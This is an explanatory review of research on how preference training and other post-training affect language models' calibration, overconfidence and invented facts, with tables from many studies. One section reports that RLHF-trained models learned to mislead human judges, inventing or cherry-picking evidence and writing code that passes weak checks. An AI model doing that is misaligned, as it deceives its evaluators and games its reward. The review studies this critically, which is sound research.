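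A KL penalty slows this down. The best guess earns 0.2 more than the second guess on average, so by the earlier formula for the optimal solution, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. Its probability rises from 60% to 69% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 99% when $\beta$ is 0.05.

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same reward would raise the model's confidence in a best guess that is right 90% of the time from 90% to 98%. A temperature of 1.85 brings the two inflated figures, 69% and 98%, back to 61% and 89%. The correction isn't exact, but it suggests why a single temperature could have worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues.

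On the first type of question, the model's top answer is false 40% of the time, both before and after training. Randomly sampled answers are false 48% of the time before training, and training lowers that rate towards 40%. This means a model can become badly overconfident while giving fewer false answers, so overconfident probabilities are poor evidence that training has taught a model to invent details.

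### Confidence stated in words

Chat models may represent their uncertainty better than their token probabilities suggest. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat to state how likely their answers were to be right. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, this held even after the researchers adjusted the token probabilities with temperature scaling.

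All five models had already gone through RLHF, so the study can't show whether RLHF improved or worsened their stated confidence. In Leng and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, confidence ratings clustered at the top of the scale after preference training.

Correcting a model's probabilities doesn't fix its overconfident wording either. When Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature to its maximum, models still produced more expressions of certainty than hedges.

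Stated confidence can also be too low. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked recent models to match three handwritten exam answers to the age and gender of their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a confidence of 88%. Three texts are far too few to say how either model behaves in general.

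### One dataset, three training methods

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that the training objective explains much of this. Base training and SFT minimise a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Reinforcement learning and DPO reward the model for favouring the better answer, but not for matching its probabilities to those frequencies.

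They tested this by training Qwen3 4B, an open chat model from Alibaba, in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmark tasks. One copy got SFT and another got DPO. The third got GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that judges each answer against others to the same prompt, with a correctness-only reward. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the options. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and used the probability of "Yes". These are averages over the seven tasks, with AUC again measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

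| Xie, Liu and Yao | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie, Liu and Yao write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The only average that got worse was AUC under DPO. The experiment shows that SFT can correct an overconfident model, at least on the kinds of questions it trains on, and that more GRPO or DPO on the same data doesn't. It can't show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through GRPO.

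The contrast is clearest when the answers are sorted by confidence into ten equal groups. On CommonsenseQA, the second least confident group after DPO averaged 100% confidence, but 62% of its answers were right. After SFT, the corresponding group averaged 61% confidence, and 61% of its answers were right.

GRPO also made the model too sure that some of its right answers were wrong, so "overconfidence" describes only part of the effect. On trivia questions, answers in the fifth group after GRPO had an average confidence of 1%, although 44% of them were right.

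Xie, Liu and Yao's DPO pairs contained no human judgements. The preferred answer was always the SFT training label. The rejected answer was a random wrong label for the multiple-choice and self-assessment tasks, and an empty string for mathematics and trivia. The experiment therefore tests the DPO objective, not the effect of raters who like a confident tone or miss an invented reference. AUC fell even though the preferred answer was never a false one.

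Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. Calibration didn't collapse, despite the title. On 1,000 exam questions, ECE was 0.097 without this training and 0.103 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

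This is weak evidence that biased rewards are harmless. The run lasted only 750 steps, and the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. Sahoo also rewarded confident wording but measured the probabilities of the options A to D, which the wording may barely affect.

### Models before and after DPO

Most comparisons that use ordinary DPO models find poor calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B, measuring confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. The version trained with SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version trained with SFT alone were better calibrated. DPO also had the worst calibration of the four methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), though further fine-tuning improved its calibration.

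The damage seems largely repairable, as it was with Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.252 on medical questions for a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT and DPO. The researchers cut this to 0.054 by using a base model's confidence as a guide, without any labelled answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had lower ECE than the base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, across model sizes and three ways of measuring confidence. So post-training doesn't always damage calibration, and the result may depend on the test as much as on the model.

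### Confident errors in five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that post-training is "a primary driver" of confident errors. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained counterparts, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. The post-trained models produced 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models.

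Those multiples look less dramatic beside the number of confident answers, because post-training also produced many more confident answers that were right. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts:

| Huang, Li and colleagues | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
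|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

On this measure the increase is still serious, at roughly three- to tenfold. A calibrated model would get at most 5% of these answers wrong. All five base models met this standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

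A post-trained model's confident error may be one the base model already made. The post-trained Qwen3 8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan (it's Regina) with a probability of 98.7%, but the base model may have given the same answer less confidently.

Huang, Li and colleagues score each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a four-token answer that scores 95% has an overall probability of about 81% (0.95⁴).

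A high token probability also doesn't mean that a model will give the same answer when it is told it can decline. The researchers told the models to reply "I do not know" unless they were completely confident. With that instruction, Qwen3 8B avoided 75% of the confident errors in a test sample, but it also lost 35% of its confident right answers. Mistral 7B avoided only 8% of its confident errors.

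**Inconsistent counts.** The paper's tables give conflicting figures for the same models. The main table shows Qwen3 8B's confident errors rising from 50 to 1,768, or 35-fold, while another shows them rising from 92 to 924, or tenfold. The main table also shows Mistral 7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, but a breakdown of the same questions shows it rising on both benchmarks, from 28.5% to 38.2% and from 45.1% to 59.6%. These accuracy results can't both be correct. Every version of the counts shows an increase of about tenfold or more, so the direction is probably right, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

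A program marked answers by string matching against accepted names, so it might have marked a chat model's right answer wrong if the phrasing was unusual. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and found that 98.6% were real errors, so this problem probably had little effect on the headline counts. The check doesn't show whether the program marked less confident answers correctly, and those also affect accuracy and ECE. Marking errors could help explain why Huang, Li and colleagues found that post-training raised Qwen3 8B's ECE from 0.042 to 0.400, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that post-training lowered ECE for Qwen3 models.

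**Chat templates.** Chat models normally receive a question wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. To see whether this wrapping caused the confidence, the researchers removed it:

| Confident errors | Base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

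The paper's results don't support its conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of the increase. Without the template, about half of the increase remains for Mistral, a third for Qwen3 and 15% for Llama 3. The prompts also differed in another way, although the paper describes them as identical. The base models got two worked examples and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the post-trained models got only the question.

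### How much each stage adds

The five pairs can't isolate preference training, because the post-trained models had been through SFT as well and sometimes other kinds of training. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore also tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. After SFT and DPO, its developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right. The third column is again calculated from the paper's figures, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens:

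| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

Post-training added 789 confident errors, 25% of them during SFT, 46% during DPO and 29% during RLVR. Although DPO added the most, SFT raised the share of confident answers that were wrong slightly more than DPO did, and it lowered entropy more.

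The RLVR stage added 231 confident errors, as we would expect from the example of the 60% guess. This complicates the argument about raters, because the reward in this stage comes from a program that checks answers and doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Preference training probably contributes to overconfidence, but it is one of several stages that do, and some of its contribution may come from optimisation in general. These results also come from a single sequence of checkpoints, in which each stage started from the model the previous stage produced.

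A second sequence, from Mistral 7B to a chat model called Zephyr, is harder to interpret because the answers got longer at each stage. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The base model's answers were about 3 tokens long, the SFT model's about 10 to 12, and the DPO model's about 30 to 40. Answering in full sentences lowered the SFT model's average probability below the 95% threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

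In the paper's cleanest test of preference training, Huang, Li and colleagues held everything else fixed and ran DPO on a finished Mistral 7B chat model for one pass through 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before the run and between 1,595 and 1,718 after it, a change of −1% to +6% depending on the dataset and $\beta$. The highest count came from Anthropic's preference data. On the other dataset, errors rose as $\beta$ fell, which fits the earlier formula. These effects are tiny beside a tenfold increase, but a short run on a model that has already had post-training may understate DPO's effect on a fresh one.

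### Limiting how far DPO pushes

Huang, Li and colleagues blame the shape of the DPO loss. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The loss keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows, so training never reaches a point where the gap is wide enough. Their alternative replaces $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a ceiling:

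$$M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the old model's first-token entropy and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The ceiling is 3.8 when the old model puts all its probability on one token and falls to 1.4 when it gives every token equal probability. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches the ceiling, the pair stops affecting the model. The lower ceiling is meant to weaken training on questions where the old model had little information about the answer.

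The theory is also incomplete, because DPO can widen $\Delta$ by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely. Even if $\Delta$ keeps growing on the training pairs, the model won't necessarily be overconfident on new questions.

In practice the ceiling mattered only when training went on for a long time. These are the confident errors for the same Mistral 7B chat model, which started with 1,615:

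| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a ceiling | Reduction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The small effect after one pass makes sense because the pull on a pair weakens as its gap grows. At $\beta\Delta = 3.8$, the pull is already down to about 4% of its initial strength, so removing the rest with the ceiling changes little in a short run. The advertised 35.3% reduction in confident errors is relative to a model that eight passes of ordinary DPO had made much worse. That model's accuracy was 43.8%, down from 47.6% after one pass. Compared with the model before any of this training, the model trained with the ceiling made 3.5% fewer confident errors.

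The ceiling also didn't stop the model from becoming more overconfident on average. From the first pass to the tenth, accuracy under the bounded version stayed at 47.6% while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 to 0.363.

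## Whether preference training increases false content

A model can become more confident without stating any new falsehoods, so counting false statements before and after preference training is a more direct test. The result depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. OpenAI's InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, its base model, but more than twice as often as the SFT model that its reinforcement learning started from.

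### Additions to a supplied text

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark whether each answer contained a hallucination. The reported rates cover only tasks based on a supplied text, such as summarisation, which the paper calls "closed-domain". The paper's text compares GPT-3, at 41%, with InstructGPT, at 21%. The blog post that announced the models, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), likewise reports in its text that they make up facts less often than GPT-3. But the figures that OpenAI published with the post also cover the SFT model:

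| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination rate, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

It's unclear why InstructGPT's rate is 17.2% here and 21% in the paper, but both figures are more than double the SFT model's.

To isolate the effect of preference training, we should compare InstructGPT with the SFT model rather than with GPT-3, because SFT alone had already cut the rate from 41.4% to 7.8%. Reinforcement learning then reversed more than a quarter of that improvement. GPT-3 is also a weak baseline because it only continues text, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The raters had some influence on the SFT model too, because OpenAI used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

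The increase from 7.8% to 17.2% supports the claim that preference training increases invention, but it doesn't fit the usual explanation very well. The contractors had the source text, so they could have checked for additions without looking anything up. Perhaps they didn't read closely enough, or noticed the additions and still preferred the fuller answer. OpenAI had put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness during training.

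Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds that an answer contained made-up information by about 2.5, but even a weak preference for additions among the contractors could have caused this. If all answers with additions had one score and all answers without them had a lower one, the earlier formula would require a gap of $0.9\beta$ between the two scores. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the contractors would have chosen the answer with additions 61% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, they would have chosen it 51% of the time, a preference too weak for anyone to notice in the raw choices.

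These tasks were also a small part of what people used the models for. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up 8.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model, while open questions made up 12.4%.

### Common misconceptions

InstructGPT did much better than the SFT model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-3 scored 0.224, the SFT model scored slightly lower, and InstructGPT scored 0.413.

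Abstaining more often probably can't explain the improvement. According to Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, and "I have no comment" isn't informative. When a prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" when uncertain, the RLHF models tended to be truthful and uninformative instead of confidently wrong, and GPT-3 wasn't as good at this. So RLHF hadn't removed the models' ability to abstain, at least when prompted to.

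The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues call the gains "small but significant", which is hard to reconcile with a doubling.

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as that Edison invented the light bulb, which is different from making up details. Many raters can spot these misconceptions, so preference training could plausibly reduce them while increasing invented details. A better TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence about invention.

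### Longer answers

RLHF could also raise a hallucination rate simply by making answers longer. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers. They then collected crowdworkers' choices between pairs of its answers, fitted a reward model and ran PPO. They repeated the process with simulated raters, which were 13 versions of prompted OpenAI models with random noise added to their choices.

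| Average length in characters | Human raters | Simulated raters |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT | 278 | 278 |
| Best of 16 SFT answers, chosen by the reward model | 565 | 571 |
| PPO, early in training | 683 (40 steps) | 638 (20 steps) |
| PPO, later in training | 496 (200 steps) | 863 (80 steps) |

The crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and chose answers with lists 69% of the time. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 16 doubled the average length without further training, so the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. People preferred the PPO model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the SFT model's answers.

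Length alone might account for the whole increase in InstructGPT's hallucination rate. OpenAI counted the share of answers containing any addition, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If each part of an answer independently has the same chance of containing an addition, making the SFT model's answers 2.3 times as long would raise their failure rate from 7.8% to 17.2%, which is InstructGPT's rate. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, 40 steps of PPO made answers 2.5 times as long, but InstructGPT's summaries probably had less room to grow than answers to open questions.

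If length is the explanation, preference training still exposes users to more false statements, but it does so by rewarding length, which a developer can limit without checking any facts.

AlpacaFarm's outputs give an example of how this happens. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model answered only that the German people did. The PPO model trained on human choices gave a short history of the city, which credited its expansion to "Mayor Otto von Bismarck". Bismarck was chancellor of Germany and never mayor of Berlin. The PPO model trained on simulated choices claimed that the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and that the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". Berlin didn't exist in Roman times.

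The longer answers contained more false details than the SFT answer, but also more true ones, such as the date of the fall of the Berlin Wall.

The SFT model could also invent details in a single sentence. When asked how many black holes are known to exist, it answered "nearly 100 million", far more than astronomers have identified.

Dubois and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to consider accuracy and warned them that AI answers often contain made-up information. But they paid $0.25 per pair and expected each comparison to take no more than a minute, so the workers had little chance of catching the Tubal and Jabal tribes. The researchers write that it isn't clear whether preference training improved their models' faithfulness or knowledge.

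### False claims as a share of all claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, measured false claims as a share of all claims, which removes the most obvious effect of length. They were testing a reward based on fact-checking, and for comparison they also trained two Qwen3 models with a reward from an AI judge that rated the overall quality of answers from 0 to 10. This is close to preference training because their training method, GRPO, compares answers with one another.

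They had GPT-4.1 split long answers into separate claims, then had a smaller model check each claim against retrieved documents. For short questions, they told the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain and counted wrong answers as a share of all questions:

| Chen and colleagues | 8B, before | 8B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims, biographies | 76.2% | 80.4% | 81.9% | 82.6% |
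| False claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 50.3% | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 48.0% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

WildHallucinations is another test of long answers, while PopQA uses short factual questions and GPQA uses multiple-choice questions. Averaged over the two tests of long answers, the share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for the 8B model and from 66.2% to 68.1% for the 4B model. The increases are small, but false content rose in all four comparisons for long answers and fell in all four for short answers.

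When the 8B model had to answer every question, its accuracy after training fell from 20.2% to 19.2% on PopQA but rose from 48.2% to 52.2% on GPQA, so training didn't simply reduce its knowledge. In a biography, the model can also make more or fewer claims, and training may have changed how many it makes. When the model could abstain on PopQA, its wrong answers became rarer after training, although its accuracy on compulsory answers fell slightly, so it probably abstained a little more. That goes against the idea that such judges always discourage abstention.

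Length could still affect the result indirectly, because the model may run out of facts it knows as a biography gets longer. For the 8B model, the share of true claims fell from 23.8% to 19.6%. The share would have fallen by the same amount if the model had kept the same number of true claims and added 21% more claims, all of them false. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the same starting model for checked facts, its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in false claims, so the claims the model adds when it writes more may be nearly all false too.

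The judge seems to have cared little about accuracy. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, correcting a factual error raised its score by only 0.1. GRPO can turn even a gap of this size into a strong signal, because it works with standardised scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.1, the 0.1 gained by a correction equals two standard deviations. If the answers also differ in thoroughness and score 7.0, 7.1, 9.0 and 9.1, the same 0.1 equals only a tenth of a standard deviation, so the model learns mainly to be thorough.

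Another possible explanation is that the training damaged the models more generally. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 8B model's score fell from 87.2% to 82.2% and the 4B model's fell from 86.1% to 74.3%. The 8B model's score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K also fell, from 92.8% to 88.1%. On AlpacaEval, where a different AI judge compares answers and adjusts for length, the 8B model barely improved, from 54.7% to 55.0%. The models may have learned some quirk of the judge that made them slightly worse in many ways, including accuracy.

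Reinforcement learning itself doesn't explain the increase, because the reward for checked facts greatly reduced false claims with the same algorithm and starting models. However, Qwen3 had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows the effect of further training with an AI judge. The effect on a model that has only been through SFT may be larger or smaller.

The error rates are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues counted a claim as false if the retrieved documents didn't support it, and some of those claims may be true. If the AI judge encouraged more obscure details, some of the increase could come from true claims that the checker couldn't confirm.

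Lin, Gao and colleagues also found that conventional training doesn't make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. They attribute this to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so preference training explains only part of the increase. A model can also state more false facts just by giving longer answers, even if the share of its claims that are false stays the same.

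### Wrong answers that convince people

Preference training could also make falsehoods harder to notice without making them more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using 250 reading-comprehension questions and 250 programming problems.

For the reading questions, a model had to choose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned it on human arguments, and then ran PPO with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models.

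Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers from before and after RLHF. They had the passage and three minutes per question, and didn't know which model had written an answer. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people tested each program with an average of about 2.4 simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements and 0.49 between human judgements and the full set of tests. Ten students then judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests.

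RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often:

| Wen and colleagues | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
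| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the difficulty of those questions can't explain the increase. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, people were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The earlier illustration of when answering is better than abstaining assumed that the chance of raters catching a false answer was fixed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, that chance fell from 53% to 30%. In the illustration, abstaining is never worthwhile when the chance is below one-third. If each round of training makes raters worse at catching falsehoods, collecting new labels from the same raters could make the problem worse.

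Wen and colleagues read people's comments to learn why the wrong answers were convincing. After RLHF, the reading model sometimes cherry-picked evidence from the passage or invented evidence, and it made consistent arguments for false conclusions. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

The fabricated evidence is the most relevant finding here because an invented quotation from a story is an invented detail. But the main measurements cover whether final answers were correct and whether people believed them, so they don't show how much more often the model fabricated evidence after RLHF.

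The programming result is weaker evidence about preference training, because its reward did not use preference judgements. It does show that a model can learn to pass a weak check without getting better at the task, and that the programs that pass the check also fool people.

### What the model and the reward model could see

The reading experiment has a serious problem. Other researchers examined the published code and found that it gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each passage during reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated 86% to 89% of them insufficient.

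This explains much of why RLHF didn't make the model more accurate. If 88% of questions are unanswerable and the model guesses between two options on those, its accuracy can't exceed about 56%, even if it gets all the answerable ones right. Its accuracy was already around 50%, so it had little room to improve its answers, though it could still learn to argue for them better.

The reward models didn't have access to the passages during this training. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The coding model didn't have the whole task description for about a third of the programming problems, but this is less likely to explain most of the programming result.

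The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using Llama 3.1 8B, which can process much longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Its accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their reproduction of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but here it didn't, so the earlier decline must have depended on the older model or the prompts.

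The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information to imitate real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. They also pointed out that popular reinforcement learning software often shortens texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for deception.

The reply is reasonable for the reward models. If raters can't check a docket number, a reward model that can't see the evidence is a fair, if extreme, imitation of them. It is extreme because the people in the experiment had three minutes to skim the passage. But the reply doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. A chat model that lacks information can say so, whereas this model had to pick an option and defend it. The experiment therefore can't show whether preference training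 leads a model to invent details instead of abstaining.

The critics' results don't show that the original finding about people was wrong, either. The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the reward model trained on judgements of arguments. A model whose accuracy rises to 72% may also get better at defending the answers it still gets wrong.

Still, their two runs come close to the experiment that would best test the argument about raters, which would change only the raters' ability to check. Unfortunately, they changed what the model could see at the same time:

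| Accuracy after RLHF | Reward model sees the passage | Reward model doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the full passage** | 72% | not tested |
| **Model sees the opening** | not tested | near chance |

The important cell is the top right, where the model could find the correct answer but the reward model couldn't tell whether it had. If accuracy still rose, perhaps because true answers are easier to argue for, then raters' inability to check answers would matter less than the argument implies. If accuracy stayed flat and invented quotations became more common, that would be good evidence that preference training rewards invention when raters can't check. The experiment should also let the model answer "I don't know".

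### The main comparisons

| Study | Comparison | Judge used in training | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, closed-domain tasks | GPT-3, SFT and RLHF models | Contractors, through a reward model | 41.4%, 7.8% and 17.2% of answers had made-up information | Longer answers could explain the increase after SFT |
| Ouyang and colleagues, TruthfulQA | The same models | The same | Scores of 0.224, 0.206 and 0.413 | Tests misconceptions more than invented details |
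| Dubois and colleagues | SFT model before and after PPO | Crowdworkers, through a reward model | Answers up to 2.5 times as long | Only examples of invented details |
| Chen and colleagues | Finished Qwen3 8B before and after GRPO | AI judge of overall quality | False claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%; wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4% | Small changes, and some other skills got worse too |
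| Wen and colleagues, reading | SFT model before and after PPO | Reward models that couldn't see the passage | Accuracy barely changed; people accepted about 24 points more of the wrong answers | Model saw a tenth of the passage and couldn't abstain |
| Critics' version of the reading experiment | Llama 3.1 8B before and after PPO | Reward model that could see the passage | Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% | No human evaluation |

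## Other causes of invented details

Base models invent details without any preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause. The main alternatives are text prediction itself, example answers that contain facts the model never learned, rewards that give no credit for abstaining, and rewards for right answers that also reinforce the false claims accompanying them.

### Text prediction

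Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will state falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Their proof starts from the idea that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the other 364 dates can't reliably write the real one.

To make this precise, they turn the language model into a classifier:

1. Collect the plausible statements on some subject. Call the set of true ones $\mathcal{V}$ and the set of false ones $\mathcal{E}$.
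2. Build a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random.
3. Label a statement true if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and false otherwise.

The share of falsehoods in the model's own output then has a lower limit that depends on how often this classifier is wrong:

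$$\text{err}_{\text{output}} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classifier}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Ordinary training on text keeps $\delta$ small, because if there were a gap, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

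Suppose the training text never mentions a particular woman's birthday, and the model has to name a date. The best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date false and $\delta$ is zero. The true date makes up half the test, so the classifier is wrong half the time. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

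We can estimate how often a model will be asked about a birthday it has never seen by counting the birthdays that appear only once in its training text. Suppose the text has ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's and one each about two private citizens. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't mention that person. So 20% is a reasonable guess for how often the next birthday question will be about someone new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues use it to derive a rule of thumb. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

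The exact result is weaker. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}_{\text{output}} \geq s - \frac{2}{\min|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training statements that concern a fact seen only once, and $\min|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). For a calibrated model, a million statements and an $s$ of 20% guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%. With 100 million statements, the guarantee rises to 18%.

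Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and still has an error rate close to $s$. All of its errors concern people who don't appear in that data, so the result doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts that appear only once.

That algorithm also abstains on a question exactly as often as the training text does, whether or not it has the answer. People who write web pages about an obscure person rarely mention that they don't know her birthday, so text prediction does little to train a model to abstain.

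Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives an informal version of the argument, comparing a model to a student who writes "John Smith" for every name he can't remember. According to the essay, training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. That isn't quite right, because any probability the model gives to a wrong date is probability it can't give to the right one, which raises the loss. But a text predictor can't leave the question blank, because it always has to assign its probability to some text.

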